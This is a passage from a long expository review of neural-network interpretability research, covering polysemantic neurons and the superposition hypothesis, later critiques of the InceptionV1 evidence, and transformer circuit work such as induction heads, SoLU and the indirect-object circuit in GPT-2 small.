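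The detailed studies of curves and high-low frequencies together cover 25 neurons, or about 0.25 percent of the network. Cammarata and his colleagues expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. At that pace, a single team would need centuries to study all 10,000 neurons. The researchers said that they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that most neuron families wouldn't need such thorough treatment. In 2020, Olah still listed fully understanding any one network as a challenge for the field. Another difficulty was that some neurons, such as the one that responds to both cats and cars, seemed to have no single meaning.

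## Neurons that respond to unrelated things, and the superposition hypothesis

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1. In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They interpreted its feature visualizations as showing that it responds to eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature."

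Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on a judgment about which things are unrelated. Olah's team didn't apply the label to the neuron that responds to dogs' heads facing either way, because both are dog heads. By the same reasoning, 4e:55 would no longer count as polysemantic if someone found a property that explained its responses to both cats and cars.

Such neurons appeared to be common. In *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Lawrence Chan (2024) writes that every serious attempt to interpret the neurons of a realistic image or text model had found polysemantic ones. He mentions, for example, image-model neurons that respond to both poetry and dice.

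### One weight with 25 meanings

Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to study because a weight can be interpreted only if the neurons at both ends can. A positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector means that wheels count as evidence for a car. But if the earlier neuron responds to cat faces and car fronts, and the later one to kittens and trucks, a single positive weight connects four pairs of features. Training may have produced that weight because cat faces are evidence for kittens, because car fronts are evidence for trucks, or for both reasons. In any case, the weight also makes cat faces count as evidence for trucks.

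If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the weight between them covers 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of meanings, which Olah and colleagues pointed out can't be considered individually. A path through three such neurons has 125 possible combinations of meanings. The team hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into a larger one with a separate neuron for each feature, or to train networks that don't develop polysemantic neurons in the first place.

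### A car feature among the dog neurons

The team's explanation for polysemantic neurons came from the mixed4c car detector, which combines windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The researchers expected to find another car detector in the next layer, but the weights instead spread the car feature over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs.

The mixing looked deliberate, in a sense, to Olah's team, because the network already had a neuron for cars alone and then mixed its output with something else. If cars and dogs had been mixed from the start, it could have been an accident that training never removed. The team called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. A network can store cars in its dog neurons without much confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

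A later layer could tell dogs from cars even if the same neurons respond to both. Suppose each picture of a dog activates just one of three dog neurons, at 1, while a car activates all three at 1. A later neuron that adds the three activations, with a bias of −2, outputs 3 − 2 = 1 for a car. For a dog, the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The later neuron therefore detects the car, although none of the three dog neurons is a car detector.

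The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This is plausible because a layer of 512 neurons can have only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically overlap by about 0.04, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the directions are identical.

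### An observation and one explanation of it

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one possible cause. Chan wrote his post because he kept meeting researchers and grantmakers who treated the two as the same. In a layer of neurons, superposition implies polysemanticity, because if there are more features than neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one feature. But Chan describes three ways neurons could be polysemantic without superposition.

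In one, the features are few enough to fit, but they don't line up with the neurons. The rotated wheel and grass neurons from earlier are like this: each responds to both things, yet there are only two features for two neurons. Chan's own example is a small network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. Neurons can't multiply their inputs directly, but they can approximate the squares in

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

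For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. The network has only two quantities to represent, and x + y may be a natural one for this task. But a researcher who varies one input at a time will find neurons that respond when either x or y is large, and may call them polysemantic.

The network might also represent features as something other than directions. If features were directions, doubling every activation in a layer should make each feature twice as strong without changing which features are present. Chan cites an experiment on InceptionV1 in which scaling one layer's activations changed what later layers represented. He still thinks most of a network's information is probably stored in directions, because methods that assume this work so well.

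Chan's most extreme case is a network that memorizes its inputs by giving each one a binary code. Three neurons could label eight pictures from 000 to 111, and the first neuron would respond to four pictures that have nothing in common except the first digit of their codes. He doubts that ordinary training produces anything quite like this.

He had no demonstrated example of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and he believed superposition probably caused a substantial share of the polysemanticity people saw. One reader added a simpler possibility, that the neuron represents a single concept the researcher doesn't recognize. For example, someone who knows little thermodynamics might see a neuron that tracks entropy respond to both warm objects and mixing gases, and conclude that it represents two unrelated concepts.

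Superposition can also occur in representations that aren't made of neurons, such as a word embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a word. No nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so an engineer could replace the numbers with combinations of them, adjust the next layer's weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. There is therefore no reason to expect any single number to have a meaning of its own. But the embedding is still in superposition if it represents more features than it has numbers, and it may well do so.

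### From word meanings to toy models

Gorton traces the hypothesis partly to work on word embeddings that Sanjeev Arora and colleagues posted in 2016. They argued that the embedding of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of embeddings for its separate senses, such as the item of clothing and the drawn match. An algorithm that looks for sums with few terms could recover many of these senses.

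A related branch of mathematics, compressed sensing, studies how to recover a long list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries, which is possible if nearly all the entries are zero. For example, if exactly one number in a list of 1,000 isn't zero, two measurements are enough to recover the list: the sum of the numbers, and the sum after multiplying each number by its position. If the first sum is 7 and the second is 2,100, the nonzero entry is a 7 in position 300. If two entries were nonzero, these two measurements would not be enough to identify them.

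Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training can lead a neural network to use this kind of compression. The team, mostly at Anthropic, knew of no earlier work that had demonstrated it unambiguously. They trained tiny networks on invented data, so they knew the features in advance. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A number is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

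h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature, and the column Wᵢ is that feature's direction in the smaller space. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions, and b holds one bias for each feature. Training reduces the error

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over all features and examples, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network represents only the m most important features, because representing more never improves its performance. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are active most of the time. But as the researchers made the features sparser, the network began to represent more than m of them, starting with the less important ones.

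The simplest arrangement puts two features in one dimension, whose value is h. One feature has the direction 1 and the other −1, so the first makes h positive and the second makes it negative. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) recovers the second. The scheme fails only when both features are active at once. If their values are equal, they cancel and neither appears in the network's output. Elhage and colleagues found that small changes in sparsity or importance could make the best solution jump from ignoring the extra feature to storing it this way.

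### Five features in two dimensions

When the network was trained to represent five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature active 5 percent of the time, it arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 0.31 for neighbors and −0.81 for other pairs. These overlaps are the interference between features. The following table shows what the network restores with a bias of zero when feature 1 is active alone and when features 1 and 3 are both active, each at a strength of 1.

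| Feature | Only 1 active: before ReLU | After ReLU | 1 and 3 active: before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the negative interference without changing feature 1's output, but 0.31 remains for each neighbor. A negative bias can remove that too. If the directions are about 1.2 times as long and the bias is −0.45, the active feature comes out at 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 and its neighbors at 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. But this makes weak activations too small, so a feature with a strength of 0.5 comes out at only 0.28. The trained networks had a slight negative bias and somewhat longer directions, a compromise between removing interference and preserving weak activations.

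The result for two active features is much worse. The strongest output value belongs to feature 2, which wasn't in the input. Sparsity matters so much because features are then rarely active together. If each of the five features is active 5 percent of the time, two or more are active together in only about 2 percent of inputs. If each is active half the time, this happens in 81 percent of inputs, and the network does better to represent two features properly and leave out the other three.

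Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature receives:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator is the squared length of the feature's direction. The denominator adds up the squared overlaps of all the features with that direction, including its own (Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1). For the pentagon, this gives 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5. The five features therefore take up exactly two dimensions in total. In larger models with 400 features and 30 dimensions, many features ended up with such fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. The researchers thought there was a good chance that these shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model.

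The experiment showed that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not how often this happens in real networks. The team wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize" to real networks. Chan suspected that the model was wrong in an important respect, because its error formula penalizes even tiny amounts of positive interference, which a real network could probably ignore.

The paper also did not settle on a definition of "feature". Its preferred working definition was, roughly, a property that a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron to, which is difficult to check in a network with too few neurons to do so. Still, the superposition hypothesis became widely accepted. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues wrote in *From superposition to sparse codes* (March 2025) that recent evidence suggested neural networks encode features in superposition.

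### A second look at the cat and car neuron

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, withdrew his support for both of its examples in October 2026. In an essay he labels a working hypothesis, he writes that the evidence that had convinced much of the field, including him, "was misread."

His group re-examined 4e:55 using visualizations that stay close to the activations of real photographs, and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. According to 高, it responds to a fox's pointed face, a jet of flame, the tapering front of a car, and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat. Round things such as balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

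This contradicts the 2020 claim that cats and cars share nothing the neuron could be responding to. That claim rested largely on feature visualization, but a visualization containing whiskers and fur doesn't show that the neuron needs them to activate. The flames and the fireboat are the most persuasive new evidence, since neither resembles a cat or a car in any other way. Cat legs fit less obviously, although a pair of legs can form a V.

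It is also easy to find a common shape in a handful of pictures after the fact. The fairest test would be to show the neuron plain drawings of Vs at different angles, with no eyes, fur or metal, much as Olah's team tested curve detectors with drawings of curves. If 4e:55 responds strongly to these Vs but not to rounded ones, the new description is right. If it responds weakly to the Vs but strongly to a cat's eyes, the old description was closer.

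Round shapes suppress this neuron, but its output carries no information to later layers that something round is present. InceptionV1 applies ReLU, so the neuron outputs 0 for a ball, just as it may for a blank wall. Knowing what suppresses the neuron still helps a person work out what its weights measure.

### Whether anything reads the car feature

Cammarata makes a different argument about the car circuit. If a network stores cars among its dog neurons for later use, some later neuron must recover them, like the one with a bias of −2 in the example above, but he writes that "nothing reads that combination." He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that he knows of no other published example.

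In his group's account, the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera. He says the signal that something faces forward passes to deeper layers and feeds the circuits that classify cars as well as those that classify dogs. When the picture shows a car, later layers use these neurons as one clue among several, just as a car detector and a bicycle detector may both take input from a wheel detector, so no later neuron needs to separate a dog signal from a car signal.

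The two accounts predict different weights. If the network stored cars in superposition, some later neuron should respond to the whole pattern across the dog neurons, but not to any one of them alone. If the neurons detect front-facing objects, each should contribute on its own to detecting both cars and dogs, and a picture of a car from the side should activate them much less. Cammarata's group traced signals and cut connections, which is the right kind of evidence. The significance of not finding such a later neuron depends on how thorough the search was, because the weights that recover a feature could be spread over many later neurons. Even so, *Zoom In* never identified such a neuron, and anyone who claims that the network stored something for retrieval has the burden of proving it.

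### Retraining InceptionV1

The late layers of InceptionV1 looked confused in general, which two misread examples wouldn't explain. When the team first studied the last layer, it found almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata now attributes this to flaws in the network's 2014 design, which made the late layers "overflow," and to weak tools, which made them look more confused than they were.

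To test this, he retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that engineers have since introduced to help deep layers learn. He found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to the superposition hypothesis, the small ones should have had neurons that respond to unrelated things. Instead, their neurons responded to broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

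Cammarata ran a harsher test on mixed3b, the layer with the curve detectors, cutting its 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information couldn't bypass the narrow layer. All ten neurons were understandable. One responded to curves and loops of every orientation, replacing the ten separate curve detectors, and two responded to round shapes.

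These experiments are the strongest part of the case because they change the network instead of reinterpreting pictures of it, but they don't all count equally against superposition. The toy model predicts superposition only for sparse features, and those in mixed3b are not very sparse. The curve neuron 3b:379, for example, is active in 11 percent of cases. If the other 479 neurons were active as often, about 53 would be active at any given position, and no scheme could keep them apart with ten neurons. The network would then have to discard detail whether or not the superposition hypothesis is true.

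The result for the full-sized last layer is also less surprising given that the layer has 1,024 neurons and the network has only 1,000 categories to distinguish, so there is little need for compression. The results for the small versions are stronger evidence against the hypothesis, because those versions had many categories for each neuron and still didn't combine unrelated ones.

The toy models also merge related features. Chan describes one with six features in three pairs, where the two features in each pair tend to be active together. If the features are active often enough, the network represents just three things, one for each pair. A single neuron for all cars could be the result of the same kind of merging. Merging differs from superposition because the merged features can't be separated again. A network that represents only "car" has lost the difference between a taxi and a van,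 unless other neurons preserve it.

The percentages also depend on what Cammarata's group accepts as an explanation. A neuron fits a broad description such as "curves and loops" more easily than a specific one such as "curves with a radius of 60 pixels facing up and to the left." Cammarata has put the retrained network online, where readers can browse it themselves.

### Recursive generalization

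Some neurons still respond to things that seem to have little to do with one another. Cammarata attributes most of these to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing begins during training to respond to something similar, then to something similar to that. Eventually the neuron may respond to things that have nothing in common.

高 gives the example of a neuron that starts by responding to yellow rapeseed flowers. Its responses spread along separate branches to other yellow things, other round things, and things found in flower fields, including dogs. Eventually it responds to green broccoli as well. Someone who saw only its responses to rapeseed and broccoli would call it polysemantic. Cammarata found the same pattern in text, where a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself."

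Under superposition, a neuron can combine almost any two features that seldom occur together, so the combination tells a researcher almost nothing. Recursive generalization differs in that every new response has a reason, which a researcher can find by following the neuron through training. Cammarata did this with the original 2014 design, which still produces confusing late layers when he retrains it. He picked the least understandable neurons he could find and reports that they had grown into "reasonable, adjacent territory."

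A chain of associations can connect almost anything, so finding one doesn't show that the theory is right. Rapeseed and broccoli belong to the same plant family, but someone with imagination could also get from rapeseed to fire engines in three steps. One test is the order of events during training. If the theory is right, the intermediate things should start to activate the neuron before the distant ones do. Another test is to compare pairs of concepts that share a neuron with random pairs. Judges who don't know which are which should find shorter and more convincing chains for the pairs that share a neuron.

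Retraining the network from different random starting points would further distinguish the theories. If the packing is arbitrary, the pairings should differ each time, but if similarity drives the extensions, the same few kinds should recur.

Recursive generalization doesn't solve the problem of the 25 connections. A neuron that responds to rapeseed and broccoli for good historical reasons still has a single weight to each later neuron, and that weight serves both. When Cammarata calls networks "clean", he means that a neuron's jobs are related, so a person can learn what they are and read the circuit with all of them in mind. As 高 notes, he doesn't mean that each neuron does only one job. Related jobs are an improvement over arbitrary mixtures, but Olah's team had hoped that unfolding would produce a network with one feature per neuron.

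### What the theory keeps

If Cammarata is right about 4e:55 and the car circuit, the image evidence that introduced superposition to the field no longer supports it. Other image evidence is ambiguous. Gorton found that sparse autoencoders could split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into simpler features, as superposition predicts. But they could also do this if the network had no more features than neurons and the features didn't line up with individual neurons, which is Chan's first case. 高 reports that in Cammarata's own tests, an autoencoder's features responded to a range of inputs several times broader than the original neurons' range.

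None of this changes the mathematical fact that directions can overlap slightly in a space with many dimensions, or the fact that Elhage's team trained networks that exploit this. But their basic model is weaker evidence about neurons than its role in the debate suggests. It applies no nonlinear function to the m numbers in the middle, so they are more like a word embedding than like a layer of InceptionV1. The paper does include small networks that compute with features in superposition, but it describes these as limited cases.

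The dispute is therefore now about the parts of a language model that most resemble the toy model. Two studies from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, found the neurons of language models much easier to interpret than they were reputed to be. In the same month, Linsefors argued in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a typical well-trained transformer uses something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its neurons. She expects that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit.

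She also sees a much greater need for compression in the residual stream, and GPT-3's dimensions support this view. Each of its 96 layers has the usual four neurons for every number in the stream, so the model has 384 neurons for each number in the stream they share. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so experiments on it can't show whether language models store features in superposition in theirs.

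## Carrying circuits from images to transformers

At Anthropic, Olah and his colleagues set out to reverse-engineer language models, building on the Circuits thread's work on InceptionV1. They soon found that some of their main tools didn't work on text.

Feature visualization changes an image in small steps, which text doesn't allow. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "truck," so following the gradient usually produces a list of numbers that matches no token. Researchers mostly had to collect the passages that activated a neuron most strongly, which can mislead in the same ways as a collection of photographs.

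The weights of transformers were also harder to interpret. Each weight in InceptionV1 applies to a fixed place in a neuron's patch of the image. In a transformer, attention heads move information between words, and which words they connect depends on the text.

The neurons were the biggest obstacle. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published in December 2021, Elhage and colleagues report that they had little success in explaining them. The exceptions were some neurons that responded to short phrases with similar meanings, about 5 percent of the way through a model. They suspected that superposition was the cause of the difficulty. For this paper they left the neurons out and trained small transformers with only attention heads. They called this omission a major weakness because the neuron layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights.

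### A shared channel

Elhage's team treated the residual stream, the running total for each token, as a communication channel. The stream does no computing of its own, so a head in layer 10 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote, even if the layers in between don't use it.

This makes it possible to calculate the connection between any two layers. Suppose the stream held only two numbers. If an early head writes (3, 0) and a later neuron reads the stream with weights of 2 and 5, the strength of their connection is 3×2 + 0×5 = 6. If the head writes (5, −2), the strength is 5×2 − 2×5 = 0, and the head has no direct effect on that neuron. The team called these products virtual weights. In a stream with thousands of numbers, many pairs of heads can pass information without interfering with one another. The team also saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space by writing the negative of what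 they read.

### Where to look and what to copy

The paper splits each attention head into two parts that researchers can study separately. For a token with the list of numbers xᵢ and an earlier token with the list xⱼ, the head computes

score = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

output = Σ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

where the sum runs over the token itself and all earlier tokens. Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. A rule called softmax turns the scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so scores of 3 and 0 become shares of 95 and 5 percent. The table of weights W_QK determines where the head looks, and W_OV determines what it copies from there. The team called these the QK (query-key) and OV (output-value) circuits.

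Once the shares are fixed, everything else in an attention-only model is a weighted sum, so the team could multiply the weights together from the input tokens to the predictions without interpreting anything in between. This doesn't work for neurons, because their rule is nonlinear.

A transformer with no layers can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack." A layer of attention heads adds rules that involve one earlier token. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current word is "in," a head can make "mind" more likely.

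The split between the two parts also explains some odd mistakes. For example, one head might handle both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay." How much it attends to "keep" depends on the current word, but what it copies from "keep" does not. It therefore makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely after either "in" or "at," which also raises the probability of "keep … in bay." The team found many errors of this kind by reading the weights.

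By the team's measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were devoted to copying, meaning that they made a token they attended to more likely to appear again. The researchers thought they understood the model as one understands a large database. They could look up any entry, but with about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the table for what a single head copies has about 2.5 billion entries.

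### How an induction head works

A two-layer model can do something more general, because heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. The most important result is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. If the text contains A B and later A again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B.

Take the text A B C A. In the first layer, a "previous token" head looks one place back from every token and copies what it finds there. The stream then contains the following:

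| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match with the current token, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | no |
| 2 | B | "comes after A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "comes after B" | no |
| 4 | A | "comes after C" | no |

At position 4, the induction head in the second layer searches for a token that comes after A. Only position 2 matches, so the head attends mostly to that position, copies B, and raises the probability that B comes next. If A, B and C are "D," "urs" and "ley," the model has learned from a single example how to continue the name "Dursley."

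A single ordinary layer can't do this, because all of its heads read the stream before any of them has written to it. At that point, position 2 contains only the information that its token is B.

The team tested the explanation on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such text, but the induction heads still looked at the right earlier tokens. The weights also supported the explanation. In every induction head, the part that determines where the head looks strongly favored matching tokens, and the part that determines what it copies strongly favored repeating the tokens it looked at.

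Olah later reported that a software error had affected one diagram. The corrected version still showed the connection to the previous-token head, but it showed more interaction between heads than the paper had described. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### A sudden change during training

Language models generally predict the later parts of a text better than the beginning, because they have more preceding text to use. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) called this in-context learning and argued that induction heads might account for most of it.

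"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss is 0.4 lower at the 500th token, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability there as at the 50th.

The team studied 34 transformers during training, ranging from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. Neither change happened in ordinary one-layer models.

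After the jump, a model reading the opening of *Harry Potter* was better at completing "Dursleys," which had appeared earlier in the text. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter," because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley." An induction head would cause both changes.

The jump could also have come from models learning to combine layers in general, with induction heads as only one result. To test this, the researchers let each head match against a mixture of a token and the one before it, so that it no longer needed a previous-token head. One-layer models now showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This makes it much more likely that the ability to match on the previous token causes the jump, at least in small models.

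The team also removed individual heads, in more than 50,000 ablations. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads. The researchers graded their own evidence as follows:

| Do induction heads account for … | Small, attention only | Small, with neurons | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| some in-context learning? | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
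| most of it? | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The evidence is weaker for large models because the team had no ablations for them. It also had only about 15 snapshots of each during training, compared with 200 for each small model, so changes that happened at different times could seem simultaneous. The team did have examples of induction heads in the largest model that did more than copy. One matched words across English, French and German. Another worked on made-up lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3," where the number depended on the kinds of words. This head gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the right kind.

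Even "medium" seems too high a rating for the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, because a few examples can't establish a share. The in-context learning score also misses much of the difference between models. A two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model scored nearly the same, because the large model gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. Many people also use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which the score doesn't measure separately.

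### Training a model to have readable neurons

Induction heads still left the neurons unexplained. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make them easier to read by changing the rule that computes their activations. The new rule, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Large values suppress small ones. Values of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become about 2, 0, 2 and 0, while four values of 1 each become 0.25. A feature that relies on one neuron therefore keeps its strength, and one spread over many neurons loses most of it. The team hoped this would lead the model to represent each feature with its own neuron.

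On its own, the change made a model perform like one 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a step that rescales the layer's output restored the lost performance. The researchers then judged 60 random neurons each from ordinary and SoLU models, without knowing which were which. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations.

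In models with one to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 percent to about 60 percent. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33 to 42 percent. With 60 neurons in each group, this smaller rise is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

The new models had neurons for the word "die" in German, for numbers that count people, and for text in base64, a code that represents data as strings of letters and digits. In the one-layer model, the team could check these interpretations against the weights. The base64 neuron, for example, raised the probability of random-looking strings and lowered that of common English words.

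But the rescaling step that restored performance may also have brought back the problem. If a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU makes it faint but rescaling can make it strong again, so a researcher who looks only at the neurons could miss it. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right," and found that many more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word after rescaling. He knew which examples were which, so this test was less careful than the main one.

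The team later lost confidence in its measure because a neuron's strong activations turned out to be a poor guide to what it does the rest of the time. Gale and colleagues had raised much the same objection about the monarch butterfly neuron in AlexNet. Even so, the results complicate Amodei's account, since about a third of the neurons in the ordinary models passed this quick test.

### A circuit for finishing a sentence

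In November 2022, researchers at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley, described the first detailed circuit for a natural language task in a model not simplified for the purpose. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary," the indirect object. The model preferred the right name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 similar sentences, typically giving it about 35 times the probability of the other name.

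To find the heads responsible, the team used path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced what one head sent to one destination with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the right name then lost much of its lead, that route mattered. They started at the output and worked backward. In the order the model runs, the main steps are these:

1. At the second "John," several heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
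2. At the final "to," four heads pick up this information and steer later heads away from "John."
3. Three "name mover" heads look for a name, find "Mary," and copy it to the output.

The heads in the second step pass on both the repeated name and its earlier position. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes this task, quotes weights of 2.31 for the position and 0.99 for the name, so the position matters more. Some of the heads that supply the position are induction heads, which researchers knew for repeating things. In this circuit they help the model avoid a name, so knowing what a head does on one kind of text isn't enough to predict its role elsewhere.

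When the team removed all three name movers, the right name's lead shrank by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. This is a general problem with ablation, since removing a part may change little even when the model normally relies on it. Two other heads lowered the probability of the right name, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Since the model detects a repeated name, the team predicted that also repeating "Mary" would cause errors. In such sentences, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent normally. Repeating "John" once more instead produced this error 0.4 percent of the time, so extra length wasn't the cause. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

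### How complete the circuit is

The researchers tested the circuit by fixing all the other heads at their average output. The right name kept 87 percent of its lead. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came even closer to the full model, so a high score on this test can't show that a circuit is complete.

They therefore added a stricter test. If the circuit is complete, removing any set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M should have about the same effect:

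|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| ≈ 0

where F is the average lead of the right name, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The full model's lead is 3.56. Random sets of heads and whole groups passed. But when the team searched for the worst sets, it found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the entire lead. With those heads gone, the circuit and the model behaved very differently, which means the circuit lacks something important.

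The neurons may be part of what the circuit is missing. Wang and colleagues left them active and didn't study them, although the model could not do the task when all the neuron layers after the first were removed.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) later used this circuit as a case study and found that scores like the 87 percent depend heavily on how researchers do the ablation. Wang's team had described connections between heads but tested the circuit by removing whole heads.

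An average score also barely reflects whether a circuit explains the model's mistakes, because the model makes so few. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) used 60,000 prompts for this task, and the model got only 640 of them wrong. A circuit could match the model on nearly every correct answer without explaining any of the errors.

The task may not have a single circuit. Wang's team averaged over sentences that begin "Mary and John" and sentences that begin "John and Mary." *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) largely confirmed the known heads but found subtle differences between the two orders. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt and found that these circuits fall into clusters. The clusters depend mostly on the order of the names in GPT-2, and mostly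 on the wording in Pythia, another family of language models. The 2022 circuit is therefore best read as an average over several related circuits.

### What became of the three claims

The claim about circuits survived best of those in *Zoom In*, though in a different form. In 2020, a circuit was a set of connected features, and researchers studied it by reading the weights between them. Wang and colleagues call their definition "more coarse-grained" because its parts are whole attention heads, and their main evidence came from swapping activations. Among transformers, the weights themselves provided most of the explanation only in the tiny attention-only models.

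There is good evidence for universality in what induction heads do. They appeared in every model with more than one layer that Olsson's team trained, and Olah wrote in 2023 that other researchers had reproduced the general results. But the circuit that produces them can vary. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second method in GPT-2, in which an early head finds the previous A and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. The result is the same, but a researcher who expected the original circuit would look for the wrong connections.

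*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares six models from four families on the task with Mary and John. In each model, the method finds a set of directions that carry the answer. Removing them lowered the score to between 0.52 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, while removing random directions left it at 1. This shows that the models depend on those directions, which is a weaker form of universality than having the same heads connected in the same way.

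The claim that features are the basic units, and that researchers can understand them, fared worst. Engineers designed attention heads, and the same head can do different jobs in different sentences. Researchers kept the idea that features are directions mainly as a working assumption, because nobody had a reliable way to find the right directions. In 2021, Elhage's team wrote that the clearest path to understanding the rest of a transformer would require individually interpretable neurons, "which we've had limited success finding."

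## From neurons to learned features, and the return to neurons

Elhage's team had hoped to find neurons that each had a single meaning. Two studies from 2023 suggested that language models have very few such neurons, and for the next two years much of the field studied learned directions instead. In late 2026, researchers returned to neurons and found that most of those in newer models were easy to understand. Both findings could be right, because the groups measured very different things.

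### Two low scores for neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with one layer of attention heads followed by one layer of 512 neurons. The team, which included Olah, called it "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand." One of the model's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages that web browsers send to servers.

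A member of the team rated a mix of neurons and features from the team's proposed method for interpretability, on a scale from 0 to 14, without knowing which were which. The rater saw examples from the whole range of each neuron's activations, because the team had learned from its SoLU models that the strongest activations can mislead. The median neuron scored 0. Cammarata explains that this score means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

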